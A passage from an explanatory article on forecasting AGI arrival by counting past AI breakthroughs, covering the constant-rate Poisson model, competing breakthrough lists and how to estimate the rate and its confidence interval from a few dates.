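# Forecasting AI milestones by counting breakthroughs

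## What a breakthrough-count forecast is

A breakthrough-count forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some milestone, based on treating progress as a series of separate advances. The forecaster decides how many more advances the milestone requires, estimates from the dates of past advances how often they come, and uses the two numbers to calculate a date or a range of dates. The milestone is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI system that can do most of the work that people do. Explicit forecasts of this kind are rare. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, has separate headings for expert surveys, prediction markets, compute-based models and trend extrapolation, but no heading for breakthrough counts.

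The informal version is much more common. In an interview at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought AGI probably needs "one or two more big breakthroughs" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*). His candidates were continual learning (a system that keeps learning after its release), better memory, more efficient use of the text a model can process at once, and better long-term planning.

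That remark contains a number of breakthroughs but no date. In December 2025 Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. By May 2026 the estimate was around 2030, and by October it was 2028 or 2029. "One or two breakthroughs" is compatible with all of these dates. It becomes a forecast only when someone settles what counts as a big breakthrough, how often they come, and how many AGI needs.

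A breakthrough is a dated advance in AI that whoever draws up the list counts as one unit of progress towards the milestone. The breakthrough rate, λ, is the expected number of breakthroughs per year. The threshold, k, is the number of further breakthroughs after which the forecaster considers the milestone reached. The waiting time is the time from now until the k-th breakthrough.

The milestone needs a definition because "AGI" covers events that may lie decades apart. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. They also report a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. If one of those events requires three breakthroughs, we can't infer how many the other requires.

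AGI forecasts are usually compared with a crowd forecast, which is a probability distribution pooled from many people on a forecasting platform, in a market or in an expert panel. Metaculus, for example, combines its users' predictions. When the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed AGI forecasts using figures from October 2022, 314 people had contributed to the Metaculus date. Each of them could reason however they liked, so a crowd forecast has no stated threshold or rate.

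### Counting instead of extrapolating

Most quantitative AGI forecasts track something that changes smoothly. Some track computing power. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, as Epoch AI describes it, starts from the computation that produced intelligence in nature, such as a human lifetime of brain activity or the whole of evolution, and estimates when cheaper hardware, better algorithms and bigger budgets will make a comparable training run possible. Other forecasts track test results, such as the evaluation group METR's measurements of the length of task, in human working time, that AI systems can complete. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) projected that this length would double about every 170 days, so that AI systems could complete two-week tasks with 50% reliability around the start of 2028.

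Trend-based forecasts extrapolate a measure that rises month by month to estimate when it will reach the level that corresponds to a milestone. A breakthrough count has no such curve to extrapolate, because it can stay the same for years and then rise by one. In both approaches, it is hard to know what level of the measure, or how many breakthroughs, the milestone corresponds to. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), a trend-based forecast, uses how much AI speeds up programming as one of its measures, and treats the speed-up that corresponds to its milestone as much less uncertain than the corresponding task length.

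People who prefer counts generally doubt that the existing curves lead to the milestone at all. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six problems that its author thinks no amount of scaling will solve: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. On this view, AGI depends on solving these problems, and the post gives no date because progress in basic science is hard to predict. A count-based forecaster accepts that nobody can predict a particular solution but assumes that the average pace of past ones is a usable guide. Epoch AI similarly distinguished models that extrapolate inputs whose growth researchers already understand from models built on broad historical base rates. The base-rate models gave substantial probability to dates centuries away, which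 Epoch AI took to represent futures where AGI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs.

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander converted the claim that AGI needs a new paradigm into rough dates, but still preferred extrapolating from scaling to counting breakthroughs. In the past, new paradigms have let scaling continue after an old method reached its limits, so Alexander expects the next one to start wherever today's language models stop and to progress at the same speed.

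### Newman's slow and fast scenarios

Steve Newman, a software engineer with 35 years' experience who writes about AI, came close to a full breakthrough-count forecast in the January 2025 post *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* The post defines AGI as a system that could replace people in over 95% of the economy's work at a competitive cost, including in jobs that do not exist yet. Newman wanted to know which specific abilities were missing and what outward signs would suggest they were about to arrive. He thought too much of the debate treated capability as a single quantity whose growth could be measured and projected.

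The slow scenario is the slowest one Newman could make a good argument for, leaving out wars, other catastrophes and deliberate pauses. In it, the gains from enlarging models and their training data fade. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, keep improving, but mainly on well-defined tasks with clear right answers. Agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal on their own for long periods, remain disappointing well past 2030. Getting past these limits takes further breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning models or of the transformer, the 2017 neural-network design behind today's language models. Breakthroughs that size come only "every few years", and AI tools only roughly double the speed of the people looking for them. By 2035, as far ahead as Newman was willing to look, AI has changed the economy about as much as a major consumer technology would.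 The scenario has already proved too slow on agents, since progress with them is part of the reason for Hassabis's growing confidence, according to Tom's Guide.

In the fast scenario, machine-generated training data works well, computing power can substitute for scarce data and talent, and AI takes over a growing share of AI research. Even so, Newman thought the scenario needed breakthroughs. One would probably let models use external knowledge, including notes and to-do lists that they write and revise. Another would let them learn continuously, over hundreds of sales pitches or several days on one hard problem. Others would make language models useful on messy problems that are inseparable from their real-world context. Newman had no clear idea how that could happen quickly, but he included it because the scenario fails without it.

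The dating argument in the fast scenario is a small breakthrough count. Newman counted 22 months from OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, to its reasoning model o3, which he expected in January 2025. He saw arguably one major breakthrough in that time, the use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on machine-written chains of reasoning. He thought AGI needed at least several more, so it should take at least twice as long again. Twice 22 months from January 2025 is September 2028, and Newman found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of that year without a run of lucky breakthroughs, sudden large gains from incremental improvements in training, and very rapid growth in algorithmic efficiency. But doubling the time allows for only two more breakthroughs, which is a low reading of "several". Three at the same rate would take until the middle of 2030.

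Newman told readers to watch how often breakthroughs occur. He expected that reaching AGI within three or four years would require at least one breakthrough per year on a par with the arrival of reasoning models. Each would have to be a new technique, because an impressive new model would not be enough.

Readers questioned Newman's numbers. One thought that breakthroughs of this size came at least every five years, and asked why the remaining limits should then last beyond 2035. Another named seven from roughly the previous ten years, a much faster rate, though it depends on what counts as a breakthrough. The first objection is more instructive because its rate is close to Newman's own "every few years". Two breakthroughs in a decade would bring AGI by 2035 if two were enough, but the commenter had not said how many were needed. Newman replied that he meant the slow scenario to lean pessimistic.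 He declined to defend his loose use of "breakthrough" or his estimates of how many breakthroughs AGI required, how often they came and how that pace might change. He said he would love to see someone attempt a more rigorous analysis, though he did not expect it to yield a precise date.

### The constant-rate model

The simplest way to make the argument rigorous is to assume that breakthroughs arrive at random but at a constant average rate, which mathematicians call a Poisson process. Someone who rolls a 48-sided die once a month, with one side marked "breakthrough", will average 12/48, or 0.25, breakthroughs a year. That is one every four years, but the rolls may produce two in one year or none in ten. Suppose the rolls become more frequent, first daily and then every minute, and the die gains enough sides to keep the yearly average at 0.25. In the limit, this becomes a Poisson process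 with a yearly rate of λ = 0.25, in which a breakthrough can happen at any moment. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Poisson Processes* likewise presents it as the continuous-time version of a series of yes-or-no trials.

The expected number of breakthroughs in t years is λt, so ten years at this rate bring 2.5 on average. In this constant-rate model, the gaps between breakthroughs follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/λ, here four years. This distribution is memoryless, which means the expected wait for the next breakthrough is the same however long it has been since the last one. If a bus comes exactly every 16 minutes, someone who has waited 15 knows it is close. But if the gaps between buses were memoryless, the expected remaining wait would be as long as it was at the start.

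The waiting time for the k-th breakthrough is the sum of k such gaps. Random's *The Gamma Distribution*, an online probability text, works out its properties. The sum follows a gamma distribution, and because the gaps are independent their averages and variances simply add up. One gap has mean 1/λ and variance 1/λ², so k gaps have mean k/λ and variance k/λ². The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread around the mean, is the square root of the variance:

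mean wait = k/λ  standard deviation = √k/λ

For the chance of reaching the milestone by a given year, it helps to turn the question round. The k-th breakthrough has happened within t years exactly when at least k breakthroughs have happened in those t years. So one adds up the probabilities of falling short, with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k − 1 breakthroughs, and subtracts the total from 1:

P(k breakthroughs within t years) = 1 − Σ(j=0 to k−1) e^(−λt) (λt)^j / j!

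Here P is the probability, and Σ means to add up the expression after it for every whole number j from 0 to k − 1. The expression is the probability of exactly j breakthroughs in t years, and each of these values of j is fewer breakthroughs than the k needed. The constant e is about 2.718. The factorial j! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to j, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! is 1 by convention.

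With illustrative values of λ = 0.25 and k = 3, the mean wait is 3/0.25 = 12 years and the standard deviation is √3/0.25, about 6.9 years. To calculate the chance within ten years, we use λt = 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 and e^(−2.5) ≈ 0.0821.

| Breakthroughs in ten years | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0821 | 0.082 |
| 1 | 0.0821 × 2.5 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.0821 × 2.5² / 2 | 0.257 |
| 3 or more | 1 − (0.082 + 0.205 + 0.257) | 0.456 |

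The chance of three breakthroughs within ten years is therefore about 46%, even though the mean wait is twelve years. The mean is higher than both the most likely wait, 8 years, and the median, 10.7 years, because a wait cannot be shorter than zero but can be very long. A forecaster who reports only the mean leaves out most of what the model provides, including a 10% chance that the wait is under 4.4 years and a 10% chance that it is over 21.

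These numbers are also a fair reading of Newman's slow scenario, taking "every few years" as every four and "several" as three, though he did not choose the numbers or do the calculation. With them, the model gives a 46% probability of AGI by early 2035, whereas in the scenario AGI has not arrived by then. The slow outcome requires a larger threshold or some bad luck in addition to the slow rate. With the same threshold of three but one breakthrough a year, the pace Newman wanted to see for a short timeline, the probability is 58% within three years and 76% within four.

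The formula for the mean can also be used to calculate the rate of breakthroughs from a forecast wait. If Hassabis's "one or two" means two, and the middle of each of his ranges is the mean wait, then the December 2025 middle of seven and a half years implies about 0.27 breakthroughs a year, or one every 45 months. His October 2026 range of two to three years implies 0.8 a year, or one every 15 months. In this model, a shift that large requires a change in λ, k or both. Hassabis has published no such calculation, and may equally have come to think that fewer breakthroughs remain.

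### What the model assumes

The arithmetic is exact once five assumptions are in place.

- Breakthroughs are countable. Each has a date, and a list-maker can tell whether one has happened. Newman later wondered about this himself: *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025) asks whether the way to AGI will have "aha" moments, or whether it will be a long grind in which nobody can find the key insights even afterwards.
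- They are interchangeable. Any three will do when k is three. Newman's January post is stricter, since it allows that several major advances might still fall short unless they dealt with particular gaps such as continuous learning and long-horizon planning.
- They are independent. A breakthrough makes the next one neither more nor less likely, and the number that arrive in one period carries no information about the number in another.
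- The rate is steady. The expected number depends on how long a period is and not on when it starts, so the 2030s bring as many as the 2010s did, however many researchers (or AI systems) are at work.
- The forecaster knows the threshold, and the milestone arrives together with the k-th breakthrough. The model leaves no time for developing a discovery into a working system. Astral Codex Ten puts the gap between the transformer and ChatGPT at five years, most of which went on scaling up.

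## What counts as a breakthrough

A breakthrough count starts from a list of past breakthroughs, and two people rarely make the same list. In Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, Scott Alexander listed six landmarks on the way to modern language models, dating from the 1950s to 2024. A commenter on Steve Newman's January 2025 post listed seven breakthroughs from 2015 to 2024, a period for which Alexander listed three.

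### Two lists of the same history

Alexander's first three landmarks are neural networks (1950s), the multi-layer perceptron (1967) and modern deep learning (2010). A neural network consists of simple connected units, and training it means adjusting the strengths of the connections. A multi-layer perceptron arranges the units in layers, so each layer can build on the previous layer's results. Deep learning uses many layers and trains them on large amounts of data.

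The next entry is the transformer, in 2017. Earlier language models were mostly recurrent, meaning they passed a running summary of the text from each word to the next, so the thousandth word could be processed only after 999 earlier steps. According to *How did large language models get that way*, the transformer's real innovation was to drop these recurrent connections, which made much larger training runs practical. For 2022, Alexander lists chatbots and RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which uses people's ratings to train a model towards answers they prefer. The 2024 entry is chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and test-time compute, the extra computation this takes.

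The commenter's list begins around 2015 with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026) explains the problem they solve. In a plain stack of layers, the signals that train the network pass through every layer, and each layer multiplies them. After 100 layers, a signal is almost 14,000 times as large if each layer enlarges it by 10%, and only about 0.003% remains if each layer shrinks it by 10%. A skip connection gives the signal a path on which it stays the same size.

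The commenter also counts the scaling hypothesis, the idea that neural networks keep improving and gain new abilities as they get more data and computing power, and dates it anywhere from 2016 to 2020. The essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* cites as its main evidence OpenAI's GPT-3 (May 2020), which was more than ten times as large as any earlier neural network and still benefited from its size. The commenter also counts mixture-of-experts models (2023–24) and reasoning training (2024). Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks but use only a few for each piece of text, so they can grow without a matching rise in the computing power needed to run them. Reasoning training rewards a model for chains of reasoning that end in the right answer.

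| Advance | Alexander's date | Commenter's date |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1950s | – |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 1967 | – |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | – |
| Skip connections | – | about 2015 |
| Scaling hypothesis | – | 2016–20 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 2017 |
| RLHF | 2022, with chatbots | about 2017, with related training methods |
| Chain of thought | 2024, with test-time compute | 2022 |
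| Large mixture-of-experts models | – | 2023–24 |
| Reasoning training | – | 2024 |

Only three advances are on both lists, and the lists agree on the date of just one of them, the transformer. (The gaps before 2015 are not a disagreement, since the commenter was only looking at the last ten years.)

Part of the difference comes from what each person wanted the list for. Alexander treats the landmarks as branching points on an evolutionary tree. Today's chatbots have a recent common ancestor, and a much older one that they share with everything else descended from the multi-layer perceptron. Alexander is asking how far back the line leading to AGI would split off, so an improvement inside one branch hardly matters. The commenter argued that if reasoning models are big enough to count, as Newman supposed, then for consistency several earlier advances of about the same size should count too.

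Neither Alexander nor the commenter says how large an advance must be to count as one breakthrough (the list's granularity), and importance alone doesn't settle it. Every modern architecture uses skip connections, so on Alexander's tree they are as much an ancestor of today's chatbots as the transformer is.

### What goes wrong with public lists

The newest part of a list is unreliable because an advance looks important only once other people have built on it, which can take years. One reader of Alexander's post left an AI doctoral programme in 2016 thinking that deep learning was a fad, though Alexander dates it to 2010. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, so a list written in 2018 could easily have left it out. Alexander's list, published in May 2026, stops in 2024. Perhaps nothing in 2025 was big enough, or perhaps the next breakthrough has already been published and few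 people have noticed.

Publicity can lead people to count a breakthrough that didn't happen. In October 2025 the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed.

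Lists of breakthroughs merge older advances. Alexander lists nothing between 1967 and 2010, although backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a network's connections, became widely known in 1986, and the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent design widely used for language modelling before the transformer, appeared in 1997. His 2010 entry also combines several advances. *History of Machine Learning & LLMs*, a timeline on a personal website, separately lists ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million labelled images; a 2010 method for setting a network's initial connection strengths; and AlexNet, the network that became known for its performance on ImageNet in 2012. Someone who counted all three would find as many breakthroughs around 2010 as Alexander finds in all the years since. Merging older advances also makes progress seem to speed up, whether or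 not it has.

Two people can agree on an advance but date it differently, depending on whether they count from the idea, the paper that made it work or the product that made it famous. The commenter dates RLHF to about 2017, when the method was new, while Alexander dates it to 2022, the year of ChatGPT. The commenter dates chain of thought to 2022, while Alexander dates it to 2024, when OpenAI's first reasoning model came out. Neither works out how these choices affect the trend. With Alexander's dates, the gaps between landmarks since 2010 are seven, five and two years, which looks like acceleration. With the commenter's dates, they are seven, zero and five. Both count the same three advances, so the choice of date affects the apparent trend more than the average rate.

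The entries also depend on each other, which the constant-rate model rules out. Skip connections began in image-recognition networks, and *Skip connections*, a technical primer, describes them as the main carrier of information through the layers of a language model today. Today's chatbots are built on the transformer, and reasoning training needed models that could already write out a chain of thought. When one breakthrough makes the next possible, they tend to come in clusters. Three breakthroughs in a cluster are weaker evidence about the long-run rate than three unrelated ones.

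Public lists of breakthroughs omit results that laboratories keep private. In September 2026 OpenAI said that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems in mathematics, but it did not say which, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes. The proofs came out in October. A constant delay does little harm to a forecast. If every breakthrough becomes public a year late, the gaps between them stay the same, and the forecaster only has to allow for the possibility that another may already have happened.

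Newman assumed a constant delay between development and release when he counted 22 months from GPT-4 to o3. In a footnote to *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, he acknowledged that OpenAI had unreleased work, including a model called Orion, but he saw no clear sign that it was holding back much more in January 2025 than in March 2023. If laboratories become more secretive over time, a list of public breakthroughs will show a slowdown that isn't real.

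### One release, many counts

A count of breakthroughs can depend heavily on its unit. OpenAI's release of mathematical proofs on 6 October 2026, for example, contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. A family can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences or alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts and revised fourteen others. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one manuscript and a construction that two others took from it. Because these three entries were not independent, one mistake lowered the manuscript count by three.

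Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts the problems the model solved, which were 372 of about 4,000 attempted. For 127 of them, OpenAI supplied code that lets a computer check the proof. That number soon changed. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), written after the withdrawals, reports such code for about 42% of the main results, which would be roughly 156 of the 372. *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports a count by importance, with the release solving 90 problems from a list of the top 500 in mathematics.

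| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Manuscripts on 6 October | 722 |
| Manuscripts after the withdrawals | 719 |
| Families of results | 372 |
| Solved problems with computer-checkable proofs at release | 127 |
| Solved problems from a list of the top 500 | 90 |
| AI models responsible | 1 |

The items also vary greatly in importance. Infobae reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard went through 30 of the manuscripts in number theory and considered seven relevant. But the release also included a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *New Math from OpenAI* quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who thought that a human would have received a Fields Medal at once for this work.

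*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of self-accelerating AI research, cautions that the figures count manuscripts, not independent breakthroughs. For a forecast of AGI, the right number may be one or even zero, because the manuscripts are the work of an AI system, whereas the breakthroughs on Alexander's list are advances in how AI systems are built or trained. By Newman's standard, under which only new techniques count, the release is one breakthrough if a new technique is behind the model and none otherwise. Outsiders could hardly judge, since OpenAI did not even name the model.

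### Merging breakthroughs and dropping them

How finely progress is divided into breakthroughs affects the distribution of waiting times as well as the rate. Li and colleagues point out that what counts as one "idea" is a modelling choice, and that if the waits for small ideas are exponential, the waits for groups of them generally are not.

To see why, suppose that small breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate of one every two years, and that a list-maker records a big one whenever two small ones have accumulated. Big breakthroughs then come every four years on average, as they do in a constant-rate model with λ = 0.25. But they are more evenly spaced, because two things must happen before each one. Just after a big breakthrough, the chance of another within a year is the chance of at least two small ones:

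1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

In the constant-rate model with the same average wait of four years, the chance that the big breakthrough arrives within a year is 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22%. When the big breakthrough requires smaller ones first, the wait is no longer memoryless, because the expected time remaining falls from four years to two once the first small breakthrough has arrived.

Dropping entries is less harmful than merging them. If each small breakthrough has the same independent chance of being big enough to record, the recorded ones still form a Poisson process, but with a lower rate. Compared with the commenter's list, Alexander's drops skip connections and mixture-of-experts models, and merges chain of thought with the later training of reasoning models. So if the constant-rate model fits one of the lists exactly, it probably does not fit the other.

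### Smooth curves and sudden ideas

Counting also assumes that progress comes in separate steps, which some people who have looked at the data doubt. The transformer is a good test because both lists include it. If it was a sudden step forward, language modelling scores should have jumped when it arrived. But scores on the Penn Treebank, a collection of text used to measure how well a model predicts the next word, improved fairly steadily from at least 2014 through 2018, even as the first transformer models came out in late 2017 and 2018. Progress may have been somewhat faster after 2017, but the change is hard to see in the scores.

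The transformer's origins were gradual too. Attention, the mechanism it uses to relate words to each other, appeared about three years before the 2017 transformer paper and was already important in machine translation by then. Self-attention, in which a text's words attend to one another, also came before the paper. The paper combined several ideas, the largest of which was replacing recurrence. Researchers had already measured predictable gains from scaling LSTMs in 2017, so those gains did not begin with the transformer either. On this view of progress, a timeline is a few well-known names picked out of a long series of small improvements.

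*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) makes the best case for lumpy progress. It measures how much computation new methods save, so a gain of ten means that a model reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation. The study measured how performance improves with scale and extrapolated to a training budget typical of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to the transformer gives a gain of 352. Balancing model size and training data better gives a further factor of 3.7. This change is called the Chinchilla rebalancing, after the 2022 model that demonstrated it. Improvements that help equally at every scale give a further factor of 2.6. Together, the gains multiply to about 3,360.

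Because they multiply, the study compares them by their logarithms:

log 352 / log 3,360 ≈ 0.72

The transformer therefore accounts for 72% of the measured progress. The Chinchilla rebalancing accounts for about 16% by the same calculation, but neither Alexander nor the commenter lists it.

These results are compatible with the smooth benchmark scores. For small models, at around 10¹⁵ operations, the study found that all the innovations it tested gave only a 7.9-fold gain in total. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, so the modest models of 2017 and 2018 should not have shown much of a jump. As training compute increased, so did the advantage, and it appeared in the results as years of steady improvement. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* gives a more general reason to expect this. It treats removing bottlenecks to further scaling as the main aim of architecture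 research, and small immediate performance gains as a secondary benefit.

This is a good answer to the benchmark evidence, but it creates a problem for counting breakthroughs. If most of a breakthrough's benefit comes years later, as computing budgets grow, its date is a poor guide to when the new abilities arrive. The constant-rate model does not include this delay.

Someone who thinks progress is smooth can also question the 72%. It depends on extrapolating far beyond small-scale measurements, and it treats the whole change from LSTMs to a modern transformer as one innovation, although attention came years before. The study covers only the initial training of language models, so it does not measure how large a step RLHF or reasoning training was. An earlier estimate put ten years of algorithmic progress at about 22,000 times, which leaves a factor of 6.5 that the study's innovations do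 not explain. Many small improvements could make up that factor, but the transformer would still account for 59% of the total on a log scale (log 352 / log 22,000).

Other technologies offer some support for lumpy progress. A survey of 50 technologies, from ceramics to spaceflight, found that 12 had plausibly gone through a big discontinuity. Examples include the Wright brothers' work in aviation and the processes that made aluminium cheap. Critics replied that a jump somewhere in a technology's history does not make one likely at any particular moment. They also disputed some of the cases, including the MOSFET, the type of transistor that made modern integrated circuits possible. The price of computing fell at practically the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention in 1959.

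Machine translation is a clearer example from AI, though neither list includes it. From 2014, neural networks quickly overtook complex hand-designed systems that worked in a completely different way. Even a critic who attributes most of the past decade's progress to small improvements accepts this as a real break.

Jumps can also happen without any new idea. Newman suggested in another footnote that steady improvement might cross a threshold and dramatically change what AI can do, and that nobody might know where the threshold was until AI crossed it. Such a jump would appear on a list of surprising new abilities but not on a list of techniques.

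The evidence favours counting ideas over counting jumps in ability, because the effects of a large idea such as the transformer can be spread over many years. It also favours a short list of large advances over a long list of small ones, at least for training efficiency, where one or two changes account for most of the measured gain. But breakthroughs differ so much in size that treating any three as interchangeable is a strong simplification.

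### The running example

The calculations below use Alexander's list, counted from 2010. The list is recent, public, and short enough to check by hand. Alexander wrote it for an argument about how soon a new paradigm might arrive and had no statistical model to fit. The commenter's list is more detailed, but it is an anonymous reply of a few lines and covers only ten years.

The observation window, the years over which past breakthroughs are counted, runs from 2010 to 2026. Modern deep learning marks the start of the window and does not count towards the total. That leaves three breakthroughs: the transformer in 2017, RLHF and chatbots in 2022, and chain of thought in 2024. Alexander does not calculate a yearly rate, but three breakthroughs in 16 years is about 0.19 a year, or one every five years and four months.

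## Estimating the rate from a handful of dates

The running example gives a breakthrough rate of about 0.19 a year, but with only three breakthroughs the true rate could be much higher or lower. Standard statistical methods can quantify this uncertainty and show how far it should widen a forecast. All results below for the running example are original calculations.

### The maximum-likelihood rate

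The usual single estimate is the rate that makes the observed dates most probable, called the maximum-likelihood estimate. The running example has gaps of seven, five and two years, followed by two years with no breakthrough up to 2026.

In the constant-rate model, x years without a breakthrough have probability e^(−λx). If a breakthrough ends the gap, its likelihood has an extra factor of λ. The three completed gaps have this factor and the two quiet years at the end do not, so the likelihood of the whole record is:

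λe^(−7λ) × λe^(−5λ) × λe^(−2λ) × e^(−2λ) = λ³e^(−16λ)

The logarithm of this expression is 3 ln λ − 16λ, which is highest where its slope, 3/λ − 16, is zero. The estimate is therefore λ = 3/16, the same as the simple average, and the mean gap is 5.3 years.

Other rates fit the observed dates almost as well. The dates would be 56% as probable at half this rate and 40% as probable at twice this rate.

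The expression λ³e^(−16λ) contains only the number of breakthroughs and the length of the window, so the estimate would be the same if Alexander had dated the transformer to 2014, when attention first appeared. The National Academies make the same point about reliability tests of military equipment, where assuming exponential gaps between failures is mathematically equivalent to assuming a Poisson count of failures. Engineers estimate the mean gap the same way, by dividing operating time by the number of failures. Roltsch (2024), a reliability engineer, writes that government and industry have used a test built on this estimate for 50 years, and that testers assume a constant rate because it is expedient.

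### The exact interval

To find out which rates are plausible, it is easiest to start with the expected number of breakthroughs in the whole window, which is 16λ. If this number were only 0.62, the probability of seeing three or more would be 2.5%. If it were 8.77, the probability of seeing three or fewer would also be 2.5%:

e^(−8.77) × (1 + 8.77 + 8.77²/2 + 8.77³/6) ≈ 0.025

The exact 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from 0.62 to 8.77, because outside that range the chance of a count as low or as high as three is less than 2.5%. Dividing by 16 years gives a rate between about 0.04 and 0.55 a year, so the mean gap could be anything from about 2 to 26 years.

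*Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* tabulates the limits for every count from 0 to 30. They can also be found by trial and error, or more quickly from the chi-square distribution, whose tail probabilities match those of a Poisson count. For a count of three, the lower limit is half the 2.5% point of a chi-square distribution with six degrees of freedom, and the upper limit is half the 97.5% point with eight.

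The more familiar interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, does not work here. The standard error of a Poisson count is about its square root, so a count of 3 gives 3 ± 3.4, and the lower limit is a negative number of breakthroughs.

*Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution* (Porter, 2025) compares about ten ways of constructing such an interval and recommends this one, which statisticians attribute to Garwood. If many forecasters each observed a different constant-rate process and calculated a 95% interval, at least 95% of the intervals would contain their process's true rate. The proportion is often well above 95%, because counts are whole numbers and the limits have to be conservative. Porter acknowledges that the interval is commonly criticized for this, but values its other properties, such as always being wider at a higher confidence level.

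Lowering the confidence level does not help much. The 80% interval for a count of three is 1.10 to 6.68, which still allows a mean gap of 2.4 to 14.5 years. Counting more breakthroughs would narrow the interval, but slowly. The upper limit of the 95% interval is 14 times the lower limit for a count of three, and about twice the lower limit for a count of 30. At one breakthrough every 5.3 years, 30 breakthroughs would take about 160 years.

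The interval also covers only chance variation in how many breakthroughs fell in the window. It assumes that the list is right and the rate is constant.

### Where the window starts and ends

The estimate depends heavily on the observation window. Alexander's list offers several natural starting points:

| Window | Later breakthroughs | Years | Rate per year | Mean gap (years) | 95% interval for the mean gap (years) |
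|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967–2026 | 4 | 59 | 0.07 | 14.8 | 5.8–54 |
| 2010–2026 | 3 | 16 | 0.19 | 5.3 | 1.8–26 |
| 2017–2026 | 2 | 9 | 0.22 | 4.5 | 1.2–37 |
| 2022–2026 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.7–158 |

Moving the start from 2010 back to 1967 adds one breakthrough and 43 years, which nearly triples the mean gap. Moving it forward to 2017 or 2022 changes the estimate much less but widens the interval around it. The longer window gives a narrower interval only if the rate was the same in the 1970s as it is today and Alexander counted breakthroughs as carefully for the 1970s as for the 2010s.

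The AI researcher Tom Davidson faced a similar choice when he estimated the chance of AGI from the number of years in which nobody had built it. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that he looked for a date before which failure is very weak evidence about the chance of success afterwards. He mainly used 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded AI as a field. For much earlier starting dates, he gave the early years less weight, according to world population or economic growth. A breakthrough count needs to start from a date after which past breakthroughs are a fair guide to future ones. The case for 2010 is that researchers have worked within deep learning ever since, but this case is weaker for anyone who expects AGI to come from outside deep learning.

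All four windows start at a breakthrough, which the counts exclude. Including modern deep learning in the count from 2010 would give 4/16, or one breakthrough every four years, which is too fast. A window that always starts at a breakthrough contains at least one, however low the true rate λ is, so including it would make the expected count over T years λT + 1 instead of λT. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) point out in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* that an event certain to be in the sample carries no information about the rate.

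The years since the last breakthrough belong in the calculation, even though no breakthrough has ended them yet. Sevilla and Erdil give the example of earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile. The last three were in 2010, 2014 and 2015, and about seven years had passed without another when they were writing. Including those years, they calculated a 62% chance of another such earthquake before 2030. Leaving them out would have raised the chance to 84%, because the data would then cover only the five years from 2010 to 2015, when these earthquakes were frequent.

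For the running example, ending the window in 2024 would give a mean gap of 14/3, or 4.7 years, which is close to the correct 5.3. The error grows as the quiet period gets longer. If no further breakthrough came by 2034, a forecaster who averaged only the completed gaps would still get 4.7 years, but the correct estimate would be 24/3, or eight years. Kvaløy and Lindqvist (2019), in *A Class of Tests for Trend in Time Censored Recurrent Event Data*, cite earlier work finding that ignoring the time after the last event can bias the results considerably, whereas ignoring an incomplete gap at the start causes no bias and loses only a little precision. A forecaster can therefore start the window at a breakthrough but should not end it at one.

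### Giving every rate a probability

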